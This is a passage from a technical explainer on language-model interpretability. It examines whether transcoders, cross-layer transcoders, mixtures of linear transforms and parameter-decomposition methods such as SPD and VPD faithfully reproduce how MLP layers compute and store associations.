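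Reconstruction error also doesn't cover mistakes in how people describe features. Ameisen and colleagues call the gap between their descriptions and what the features really do another major source of error. They noticed it with addition, where they could check each feature against every pair of two-digit numbers. From text examples alone, they had thought one feature was for sums ending in 5, when it was really for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. That description would have been wrong even with an FVU of zero. In most subjects, descriptions can't be checked this completely.

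Published graphs usually leave out even more. To make a graph readable, Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and connections that matter least to the output. They can typically remove about nine-tenths of the nodes while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. This adds to the loss from the error nodes, and the loss is larger in simplified diagrams that show only a few paths.

### How models behave with all their MLPs replaced

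Researchers can measure the combined effect of these errors by replacing every MLP at once and running the model. Each transcoder then receives a residual stream that already contains errors from earlier layers, unlike in training. Ameisen and colleagues did this with their largest CLT for the 18-layer model, leaving attention to run as usual. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of prompts.

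The test used only prompts for which the original model predicted the next token correctly but gave it a probability below 80%, to exclude tokens that were too easy. The replacement model got half of these prompts wrong. The two models would probably agree more often on ordinary text, because many of its tokens are easy to predict.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* reports much higher agreement for Qwen-3 models with per-layer transcoders, at 98.7% for the 0.6B and 14B models and 97.3% for the 4B and 8B models. This is surprising because Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders matched the original model less often than CLTs did.

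The prompts explain part of the difference. The Qwen-3 test used 150 prompts per model, so 98.7% means 148 matches. The prompts came from three tasks in which an assistant stores, updates or looks up facts about a user, and each prompt ended partway through an answer in a fixed format. In the updating task, the model only had to choose from four words.

Reconstruction errors are less likely to change a confident prediction. If the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 95% and 3%, the gap between their scores has to change by about 3.5 before the second overtakes the first. If the probabilities are 40% and 35%, a change of 0.13 is enough. A model with the same errors on both kinds of prompt could therefore agree with the original almost always on the first kind and about half the time on the second.

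Error terms could explain the rest. When researchers trace a circuit on one prompt, they add each transcoder's exact error back into the model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* explains that this makes the model behave identically to the original on that prompt, however poor the transcoders are. The Qwen-3 memory study added error terms when tracing its circuits but doesn't specify whether it did so when measuring agreement.

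Some evidence suggests that the study included error terms. With them, agreement should be 100% apart from rounding, and the study ran its models at low numerical precision, which might account for a few mismatches in 150. The average KL divergence between the two models' predictions was only 0.0004 to 0.0026 nats, far below the roughly 0.03 nats that replacing one layer can add on ordinary text, although confident predictions would also make the divergence smaller. Shabalin and Piotrowski also describe the transcoders they tested for Qwen-3 4B as weak.

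The study found no circuits for storing or looking up facts in the smallest Qwen-3 model, and it cites the 98.7% figure to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. If the test included error terms, the figure doesn't show how good the transcoders are, and they might have missed those circuits.

Image models have held up better without their MLPs. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) replaced all 12 MLPs in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, with transcoders and tested it on icons. The transcoders explained 92.2% of the variance on average. The model chose the same label as before for 90.2% of the images, and its accuracy fell only from 74.3% to 72.9%. Accuracy alone would have hidden most of the label changes, because some labels changed from wrong to right and others from one wrong label to another.

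*DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1 schnell with transcoders and left out error terms. The paper warns that small errors can build up over the model's layers and its four generation steps. On 512 prompts, the replacement model still produced qualitatively the same images as the original, although the error of the transcoders for the image part ranged from 4% to 30%. This result may not carry over to language models, because an image can look much the same after thousands of small changes, while a sentence that names the wrong city gets the fact wrong.

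### Counting the facts that come back

None of these measurements shows how many stored facts a transcoder recovers. To find out, someone could train a model on made-up facts that occur at known frequencies, then train a transcoder on its MLPs. They could count how many facts have their own feature and how many the model still gets right when the transcoder replaces the MLPs. They would first have to check that the MLPs store the facts, because the embeddings stored them in the models Ravfogel and colleagues trained on made-up subjects. None of the transcoder studies discussed so far included such a test.

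A few studies come close to counting how many known facts a transcoder captures. Templeton and colleagues noted that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs, but they found features for only about 60% of them in an autoencoder with 34 million features. However, they counted places rather than facts about places, and did not use a transcoder.

The nearest equivalent for transcoders is Shabalin and Piotrowski's test with two-word phrases, in which about three-quarters of the selected features responded to their phrase. The test covers only the input half of each association, because it checks whether a feature responds to a phrase but not whether the feature's output is correct.

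Their results for neurons also show that a looser test could easily mislead. The best single neuron for each phrase scored 0.988 on average at separating text with the phrase from text without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But almost none of these neurons responded to the phrase in the passage that activated them most. They were probably responding to something that tended to occur with the phrase, so a count of recovered facts based on these scores would be far too high.

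Korznikov and colleagues had something closer to ground truth, because they knew the neurons of their sparse model. Their transcoder could have as many features active at once as the layer had active neurons, so it could have reproduced the layer perfectly by copying the neurons' weights. After training, its decoder vectors only roughly matched the neurons' output vectors. It got many of the individual entries noticeably wrong even with a reconstruction error of 1%.

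In another experiment, they trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the same 8,192-neuron layer. It copied the layer fairly accurately, with an error of 7.8%, lower than that of Ameisen and colleagues' best CLT, though on a much simpler model. But the smaller MLP was no easier to read. A typical neuron in it combined the work of about 150 original neurons, and one mixed body parts, expressions of time and two other unrelated patterns.

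Neither experiment tested facts about the world, and Korznikov and colleagues write that their model was too small to represent world knowledge. The average similarity they report between decoder and output vectors counts every neuron equally, so it doesn't show whether the rarely active ones had the worst matches. Since they released the models, other researchers could compare rarely and frequently active neurons to see whether transcoders lose rare associations first.

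## Does a transcoder compute its answers the way the MLP does?

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's outputs without computing them in the same way. Two programs can sort a list with different algorithms, and someone who saw only the sorted lists couldn't tell the programs apart. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a replacement produces its outputs in the same way as the original layer. If a transcoder lacks it, the associations people read from its weights belong to the transcoder, not the model.

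A transcoder with low reconstruction error may still compute its answers differently from the MLP. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) could have zero error on its training data and still have learned a different function, which would then give wrong outputs on unusual inputs. An input-independent readout is supposed to be most useful for those inputs.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, traces the problem to the switch from autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder describes what a vector contains, so any set of understandable features that adds up to the vector is a valid description. A transcoder describes a computation, and that description can be wrong even if every feature is understandable and every output is right. Olah adds that the mismatch is limited because the transcoders have to match the model after every MLP. Similarly,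 two sorting programs with the same memory contents after every step would probably be using the same algorithm.

### How transcoders add 6 and 9

Ameisen and colleagues found features that cover only the addition of a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Other features cover other pairs of final digits, such as 7 and 8. There are 55 such pairs, ignoring order, so a table read from these features could need 55 lines for the last digit alone.

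The model itself may use a more general method. Ameisen and colleagues describe work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that language models represent a number partly by its size and partly by components that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100. A component that repeats every 10 works like a clock face with the ten digits spaced 36 degrees apart, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, the position of 5. The same rule gives the last digit of the sum for all 55 pairs. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues write in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that the lookup table is accurate in a sense, but that it misses this structure and is highly inefficient.

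The form of a transcoder partly forces it to list cases. Suppose the input to a feature is a sum of one contribution from each of the two numbers, plus a constant. Writing $f(a, b)$ for that input,

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the feature must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step from the separate numbers.

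A gated neuron can have a positive activation for only one sum. Let $s$ be the sum, and suppose the neuron's gate computes $s - 4$ and its second vector computes $6 - s$. With a ReLU on the gate, the neuron's activation is 0 for sums up to 4, 1 for a sum of 5, 0 for 6 and negative from 7 on. Models may not add this way, but a transcoder would need several features to compute what this neuron computes alone.

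### A transcoder that memorised a data point

To study unfaithfulness where he knew the right answer, Olah trained transcoders on a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in its input:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Most of the input numbers were zero, and the rest were random values between −1 and 1. The transcoder found the right solution, with one feature for each number's positive values and another for its negative values.

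Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical. The repeated input was $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, and the transcoder learned a feature for it:

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

For example, let $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. On the input $p$, the feature activates at $3 - 2 = 1$ and writes $p$, which is the correct output. On an input with only one nonzero number, it stays off. The original solution uses three active features for $p$ and this one uses one, so its sparsity penalty is lower. The three features that would normally handle the numbers in $p$ had shifted so that they were inactive on it.

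Someone reading this transcoder's weights would wrongly conclude that the layer stores an association from $p$ to $p$, when the layer treats $p$ like any other input. Olah found that such features depend on how often the input repeats multiplied by how strongly training rewards sparsity. Text for training language models also contains repeated passages, such as software licences. A transcoder feature for one of these passages could be correct, because the model may have memorised the passage too, or it could be a shortcut that only the transcoder uses.

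### Comparing Jacobians

On $p$ itself, the layer and the transcoder have the same output, but they respond differently to a small change. If the first number rises from 1 to 1.1, the layer's first output rises by 0.1 and the others stay the same. In the transcoder, $p \cdot x$ rises by 0.1, so all three outputs rise by 0.1. For the first three numbers, the two Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

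Jacobian similarity treats each matrix as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine similarity of the two lists:

$$\text{sim} = \frac{\sum_{ij} (J_{\text{MLP}})_{ij}\,(J_{\text{TC}})_{ij}}{\|J_{\text{MLP}}\|_F\,\|J_{\text{TC}}\|_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Here the similarity is $3 / (\sqrt3 \times 3) \approx 0.58$, even though the reconstruction error on $p$ is zero.

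For a ReLU transcoder, the Jacobian is a sum over the features that are active on the input:

$$J_{\text{TC}}(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} \text{dec}_i\,\text{enc}_i^\top$$

Doubling a feature's encoder vector and halving its decoder vector leaves this sum unchanged, and so does reordering the features. Olah therefore prefers comparing Jacobians to comparing weights directly. The Jacobian also reflects which features are active together.

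His proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the difference between the two matrices to the training loss:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$$

Calculating this in full for a large model would take a great deal of compute. Multiplying both matrices by a random vector $v$ and comparing the results takes little compute and gives the same quantity on average, up to a constant. In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the feature for $p$, though some features for the first three numbers remained slightly inaccurate.

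A transcoder can also do well on this test without computing its answers the way the MLP does. A feature with very large weights and a very negative bias is barely active, so it adds little to an L1 penalty, but it can change the Jacobian a lot. A tanh penalty reduces the problem because it depends less on how strongly a feature is active.

Matching the MLP's Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other features, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for the active feature and nine small ones for the other features. A transcoder that copied the small components would also copy the side effects of superposition. He describes all of this as very preliminary.

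### Features that copy single neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared 13 open transcoders with the MLPs they imitate in language models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They called a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above a cut-off of 0.6 or 0.7. Unrelated directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so such matches aren't chance.

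The neurons in these models are gated and have two reading vectors, while a transcoder feature has one. To compare them, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at what a strongly active neuron responds to. When the gate is well open, the activation is roughly $g\,u$, where $g$ and $u$ are the readings of the vectors $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$. A small change in the input then changes the activation along the direction

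$$u\,w_{\text{gate}} + g\,w_{\text{in}}$$

If $g$ and $u$ are both 3, this is three times $w_{\text{in}} + w_{\text{gate}}$, and if $u$ is −3 instead, it is three times $w_{\text{in}} - w_{\text{gate}}$. Each neuron therefore counts as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative ones, each with its own reading direction.

Neuron features were a minority of the features in every transcoder, but they were active far more often than the others:

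| Model | Share of all features | Share of activations, two-thirds of the way up (cut-off 0.6) | Share of activations, average over second half (cut-off 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% | 34% |

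The first two columns of percentages describe one layer, two-thirds of the way through the model. The last column uses a stricter definition and covers more layers. Its values range from 14% to 59% across all 13 transcoders, with a median of 51%. Under this definition, the common claim that neuron features supply over half of late-layer activations holds for about half of the transcoders. Neuron features are usually rarer in early layers.

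A neuron feature is only an approximate copy of its neuron. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron was typically among the layer's most active about three times as often as its feature was active, so the feature covered only some of the inputs that activate the neuron.

Some behaviours that researchers had described with transcoders depend largely on neurons. Earlier work had found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track the model's position in a line of text and help determine when it starts a new line. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such features in layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, and seven of the eight clearest followed the activity of a single neuron.

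The result for addition was more mixed. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. These neurons respond in patterns that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, as a clock-like method would need, and zeroing them cut accuracy from over 94% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski built on this study by examining three transcoders for that layer. In one transcoder with 131,072 features, 87 features wrote to the same part of the output. Of these, 63 closely matched the output vector of one of the neurons, and responded to pairs of numbers in a similar way to that neuron.

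Removing the contributions of all 87 features lowered accuracy to 30.6%, while removing only those of the 63 close matches lowered it to 75.2%. The other 24 had no noticeable effect when removed alone, and Shabalin and Piotrowski consider them artifacts of incomplete training. That interpretation doesn't explain why removing them along with the 63 lowered accuracy by a further 45 percentage points. The 24 may act as a backup that matters only when the close matches are gone.

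### The rest of the features

Shabalin and Piotrowski then tested whether the remaining features reflect the MLP's computation. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder had a Jacobian similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP. The neuron features alone scored the same, while the other features alone scored about 0.05. In five more transcoders with larger or less sparse set-ups, the neuron features again accounted for almost all of the similarity in late layers.

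A score of 0.3 is less bad than it sounds because the maximum is below 1. With 50 active features, a transcoder's Jacobian can cover at most 50 independent directions. If the MLP's Jacobian had 1,000 equally strong directions, the best possible similarity would be $\sqrt{50/1000} \approx 0.22$. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated the actual maximum and found that the layer's most active neurons reached most of it. In late layers, these neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than a transcoder with equally many active features. The neurons have a built-in advantage because the MLP's Jacobian is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions.

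The measure also weights all input directions equally, including those along which the model's activations hardly vary. So a feature could be accurate for the changes that occur in real text and still score poorly.

Retraining is another way to tell which features reflect the layer and which are particular to one transcoder. Of the million features in Shabalin and Piotrowski's widest transcoder, only about 22,000 recurred in a second run. About 91% of the neuron features recurred, but only roughly 1% of the others did. In the 32,000-feature version, about 9% of the non-neuron features recurred.

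Those transcoders used TopK, however, and the results differed with JumpReLU. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features had about 67,000 that recurred in a second run, but only 13,000 neuron features. At least 54,000 features therefore recurred without copying any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain these features, which are the main evidence against the paper's claim that only neuron features correspond to something stable in the MLP.

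A transcoder's starting weights can change which features it learns without much effect on its accuracy. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started each encoder vector from a neuron's reading direction instead of a random one, the share of features whose encoder vectors had a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. In a comparison of the two starting methods, starting from neurons raised the unexplained variance only from 19.5% to 20.9% and slightly lowered the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. Two transcoders can imitate a layer about equally well with largely different encoder vectors, so we can't use reconstruction error to choose which set to read.

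Reconstruction error may also measure the wrong things. The pruned neurons that Shabalin and Piotrowski corrected with a linear map had a lower KL divergence than transcoders, despite a larger reconstruction error. Adding a skip connection and a further correction for each neuron reduced the reconstruction error but not the KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that part of what transcoders reproduce does not affect the model's predictions. The comparison favours the neurons, though, because their linear correction was trained directly to match the original model's predictions.

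### Patterns that no single neuron isolates

Transcoders find patterns that individual neurons mix with others, such as the two-word phrases in Shabalin and Piotrowski's test. If only neuron features mattered, there would be little reason to train a transcoder, because one could read the neurons directly with a method such as ROTATE.

How well this works depends on the transcoder. The one for Gemma 3 4B matched about three-quarters of the phrases, but on Qwen 3 4B, a standard TopK transcoder matched 2.6%. Another version, trained so that smaller subsets of its features could also reconstruct the output, matched 21.7%, while neurons matched 0.6%. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which divides each MLP into many small "expert" networks and so has far more neurons, reached 20.1% without a transcoder.

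The word "red" provides a closer look at how a transcoder separates mixed neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red" and found three relevant neurons in layer 22. One responded to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-looking words such as "ted", "teddy" and "red". Their TopK transcoder had two features that responded only to "red" and didn't match any one neuron closely. The decoder vector of one was approximately

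$$0.68\,n_1 + 0.38\,n_2 + \text{small contributions from two others}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the output directions of the red-and-transparent neuron and the colour neuron. This combination had a similarity of 0.85 to the decoder vector, compared with 0.73 for $n_1$ alone. The feature seems to pick out the cases where both neurons agree, as a reader would want for an entry about "red".

The Gemma Scope transcoder for the same layer used only neuron features on this prompt. It has an entry for "red or transparent" where the other transcoder has one for "red". As with the phrases, it is unclear whether the original model treats "red" as a separate unit.

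Most features without a close neuron match are still related to neurons. In one TopK transcoder, the neuron closest to a feature was among the 128 most active neurons on an average of 64% of the tokens where the feature was active, compared with about 1% by chance. Features that fire together with a few particular neurons could represent real combinations, even if their encoder vectors partly reflect their random starting directions.

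Shabalin and Piotrowski list several limits to their work. They used base models and mostly English text and relied on automated measures of interpretability. Their Jacobian tests covered only JumpReLU transcoders and very small changes in the input, so the other features might predict the effect of larger changes better. Their weight-based definition can also miss a feature that behaves like a neuron but has kept much of its starting direction.

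### Cross-layer transcoders and skipped steps

Ameisen and colleagues tested cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with larger changes. They kept attention fixed and added the CLT's errors back as constants, then applied the same perturbations to the replacement model and the original.

One layer after a perturbation, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew from layer to layer, and the error grew faster in the size of the changes than in their direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that holding the normalisation factors constant contributes to this.

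CLTs with more features had lower reconstruction error but were slightly less faithful in this test. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results. They were somewhat more accurate one layer later, but the largest ones accumulated errors a little faster after that.

Another experiment removed one feature at a time on 20 prompts and compared the changes in later features with those the attribution graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72. But Ameisen and colleagues warn that experiments of this kind almost have to confirm direct connections. If someone adds a feature's decoder vectors to the residual stream, the dot product guarantees that a later feature that reads those directions will respond. The experiment is informative about whether the effects of that response continue as predicted. A successful steering experiment is therefore weak evidence that a single virtual weight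 describes something the MLP does.

In a CLT, writing to later layers may reduce faithfulness. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured what fraction of each feature's squared decoder length went to layers after its own, in CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less its encoder vector resembled any neuron's reading direction, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections don't reflect the model's computation. The pattern could also arise because several layers compute a concept together, since a feature for that concept would write to all of those layers and needn't match a neuron in any one of them.

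Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a small network where there was no such ambiguity. It has two MLP layers and four inputs, each either 1 or −1, and it outputs 1 if $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer checks the two pairs:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

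If $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, then $e = 1$ and $f = 0$. The second layer combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

This is 1 only if both pairs differ.

A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly but had no active features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer produced the whole reconstruction. Four each responded to one of the four inputs with a positive answer and wrote the final result directly. The other four responded to pairs that didn't differ. A readout of the second layer's output would link it to the original inputs, although that layer's only neuron takes $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ as its inputs. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network kept the intermediate step.

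The CLT would go wrong if something interrupted the network's computation, as may also be true of the Copenhagen–Denmark loop. If someone erased $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ before the second layer read them, the network would always output 0, but the CLT would still output 1 whenever both pairs differed.

The sparsity penalty that leads a CLT to merge repeated features also encourages this shortcut. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt4 = 2$, while the vectors of four separate features would have a total length of 4. The penalty is therefore lower for adding outputs to an early feature than for activating new features later.

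Language models show signs of the same pattern. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in a similar way had roughly equal numbers across layers. Lange's group also compared graphs for Gemma 2 2B completing the text of a common software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer transcoders had general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and changing those features made the model write "selling" instead. The CLT's graph had no equivalent features and suggested plain memorisation. The two tools therefore give incompatible accounts of the same behaviour, and nobody knows the true mechanism. The comparison with the toy network is also limited, because that network has far fewer possible inputs than any language model.

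### Mixtures of linear transforms

Lindsey and colleagues propose replacing the transcoder's features with small matrices. Their sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT) computes

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x$$

Each transform $t$ has a vector $e_t$ and a threshold $b_t$ that determine, through a nonlinearity $\phi$, when it is active. An active transform applies the matrix $U_t V_t$ to the input, so its output can vary with the input, whereas an active transcoder feature always writes the same vector. A skip transcoder also contains a matrix, but it has only one and applies it to every input.

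Transforms could express addition much more compactly. Suppose one transform is active when the second number ends in 9, and its matrix rotates the first number's position on the ten-digit clock by 324 degrees. The transform would turn 6 into 5, 7 into 6 and 8 into 7. Ten such transforms, one for each final digit of the second number, would cover every pair of final digits. This example is hypothetical, but it shows why transforms might fit a model that uses number geometry.

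On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, MOLTs had much lower reconstruction error than transcoders with the same number of parameters and active units. The smallest MOLTs did better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. In the 18-layer research model, MOLTs also had substantially higher Jacobian similarity. Similarity fell as the transcoders grew, much as faithfulness had declined slightly in larger CLTs, but it was more stable for the MOLTs.

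Part of this advantage comes from how one counts active units. The matrices in the Haiku experiments had ranks from 32 to 512, averaging about 83, so one active transform can respond to about as many independent directions as 83 active transcoder features. Lindsey and colleagues give this as a reason for the higher Jacobian similarity. This difference also means that a reader doesn't have the same amount to interpret in a MOLT with 50 active units as in a transcoder with 50.

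Oldfield and colleagues developed a similar design, the mixture of decoders, at about the same time. Its transforms can have full rank. Giving each one an independent matrix would take too many parameters, so the transforms share a set of vectors and each rescales their entries in its own way. As Lindsey and colleagues describe it, column $h$ of transform $t$'s output matrix is

$$d_h \odot c_t$$

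where all transforms share $d_h$, and $c_t$ belongs to one transform. They suspect that their own low-rank matrices encourage narrower and more interpretable roles, but they haven't compared the two designs closely enough to know.

Both designs are harder to turn into a table of associations, because a transform has no fixed output vector to look up. One first needs separate features for what goes into the layer and what comes out, for example from two sparse autoencoders. If an input feature writes along $a$ and an output feature reads along $b$, transform $t$ connects them with strength

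$$b^\top U_t V_t\, a$$

This number is fixed, like a virtual weight, but there is one for every combination of input feature, transform and output feature. With 10,000 features on each side and 1,000 transforms, that makes 100 billion numbers. Lindsey and colleagues looked at the strongest ones and found them hard to interpret, probably because of interference.

The conditions that activate a transform were about as easy to understand as transcoder features. One transform was active on full stops and another on Spanish text. The matrices were harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues had more success with graphs for individual prompts, where they labelled each connection with the transforms that carried it. Some of these transforms performed recognisable operations, but many connections went through transforms that were active on common words such as "is". A "France" feature activated a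 "Paris" feature through a transform that was also active on France, so the label added little to what the two features already showed.

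## Can the weights themselves be split into readable parts?

Transcoders and mixtures of linear transforms are separate functions trained to imitate an MLP, so they may compute the same outputs in a different way. Parameter decomposition instead splits a network's own weights into parts, called parameter components, that add up to the original weights.

Many sets of parts add up to the same weights, just as 5 is both 2 + 3 and 1 + 4. Researchers therefore look for a set in which each part is as simple as possible and the network needs only a few parts for any one input.

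### How inputs help to choose a split

The recipe for the earlier three-key matrix is already a split into simple parts:

$$W = k_2 k_1^\top + k_3 k_2^\top + k_1 k_3^\top$$

Each term is a rank-one matrix, which reads one direction and writes along one direction. When key 1 is active alone, feature 2 receives 1.5. Without the second and third terms, feature 2 still receives 1, and features 1 and 3 stay off. If the drop from 1.5 to 1 is acceptable, the lookup needs only the first term.

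Turning the triangle of keys by 30 degrees gives three different terms that add up to exactly the same matrix. When key 1 is active, two of the new terms each add 0.75 to feature 2 and the third adds nothing, so removing either of those two terms halves the answer. The original split needs only one term to explain this input. Distinguishing between the splits therefore requires knowing the inputs as well as the weights.

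The choice also depends on how much error is acceptable. If feature 2 had to receive exactly 1.5, the original split would need all three terms, but the turned split would need only two.

### Weakening parts at random

Braun and colleagues introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in 2025. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, list three problems with it. Each component was as large as the whole network, so APD took a lot of memory. APD kept a preset number of components on each input and found the right ones only within a narrow range of settings. It also used gradients to estimate which components mattered, and these estimates can be wrong. For example, if a component keeps a ReLU neuron's input well below zero, changing that component slightly has no effect, but removing it could switch the neuron on.

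Their replacement, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one parts:

$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^\top$$

Part $c$ reads the direction $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. The matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, so the directions can overlap, as the three keys do.

On each input, every part has a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. An importance of 0 means that the network's output stays the same however much one weakens the part, and an importance of 1 means that the part has to stay at full strength. Measuring this directly would take far too many tests, so SPD learns to predict it. Each training step works as follows:

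1. Run the original network on an input and record its output.
2. For each part, use a very small neural network to predict $g_c$ from $v_c \cdot x$, where $x$ is the matrix's input.
3. Draw a random number $r_c$ between 0 and 1 and multiply the part by $m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$.
4. Add up the weakened parts, run the network with these weights and compare its output with the original.
5. Adjust the parts and the predictors to reduce the loss.

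A part with an importance of 0.6 gets a strength between 0.6 and 1, while one with an importance of 0 can end up anywhere between absent and intact. The loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{weights}} + \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}} + \beta_3 \sum_c |g_c|^p$$

The first term is the average squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts. The second compares the original network's outputs with its outputs when parts are weakened in all its matrices. The third does the same with one layer at a time, which gives a less noisy signal. The last term penalises high importance. Without it, the predictors could rate every part fully important on every input, and SPD would never weaken anything.

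Random strengths reveal errors that deleting every unimportant part would miss. Suppose one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Deleting both changes nothing, so both would wrongly count as unimportant. If SPD instead draws strengths of 0.9 and 0.2, the output changes by 3.5, and training has to raise their importance.

Bushnaq and colleagues found that SPD recovered the known mechanisms in every toy network that Braun's group had used to study APD, including one that stores features in superposition and one that spreads a mechanism over several layers. SPD also succeeded on two harder versions of these networks, where APD struggled. The researchers could tell which rank-one parts belonged to the same mechanism because they already knew the right answer, which nobody has for a language model.

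### Why random weakening wasn't enough

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, May 2026) extended the approach to a complete small language model. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging way to weaken the supposedly unimportant parts. When the researchers trained without one, an adversary could weaken those parts in ways that made the network's predictions worse than random.

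Random tests can easily miss such failures. For example, a model might have 1,000 unimportant parts that each change a token's score by 0.01, half upwards and half downwards. At full strength the changes cancel, and setting the strengths at random typically leaves a net change of about 0.09. An adversary that removes only the parts pushing downwards raises the score by 5, which multiplies the token's odds by about 150.

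A correct split can still show this sensitivity, because parts that share dimensions interfere slightly with one another. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore limit the adversary. During evaluation, the adversary has to use the same strengths for every passage in a batch, so it can't tune them to the noise on one passage. During training, it carries its strengths over from one batch to the next and improves them three times per step.

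VPD also penalises parts that matter too often. In some decompositions, a rank-one part seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when its reading was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. The importance penalty gives no reason to separate the two jobs. The new penalty for a part that is fully important at $n$ tokens in a batch is proportional to

$$n \log_2(1 + n)$$

Splitting a part that matters at 1,000 tokens into two parts that each matter at 500 lowers the total penalty from 9,967 to 8,969.

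Finally, VPD keeps whatever the parts fail to capture as a leftover matrix:

$$\Delta = W - \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

With $\Delta$ included, the sum equals the original weights exactly. VPD always treats $\Delta$ as unimportant and trains it to be small.

### A language model in ten thousand parts

The decomposed model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and was trained on a subset of the Pile, a large public text collection. Its MLPs are the plain two-matrix kind, with 3,072 neurons each. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed VPD up to 38,912 rank-one parts for the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices, and it used about 10,000. On average, 205 parts had an importance above zero at each token, with 92 in the last layer and only 19 in the second. The researchers suspect that something went wrong in decomposing the second layer.

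In APD, each component is as large as all 24 matrices together. Storing 38,912 components this way would take about 1.1 trillion numbers, compared with 121 million for the rank-one parts.

The decomposition leaves out the embedding matrix, which the model also uses for unembedding. This matrix contains 38.6 million of the 67 million parameters. Facts stored there, as they are in the models that Ravfogel and colleagues trained, would not appear in any part of the decomposition.

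Finding the parts also took a lot of data. VPD's training run used 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the original model's. VPD replaces SPD's tiny importance predictors with an eight-layer transformer. Going by its listed dimensions, this transformer has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Its input is that model's activations at every position in the passage, including later ones.

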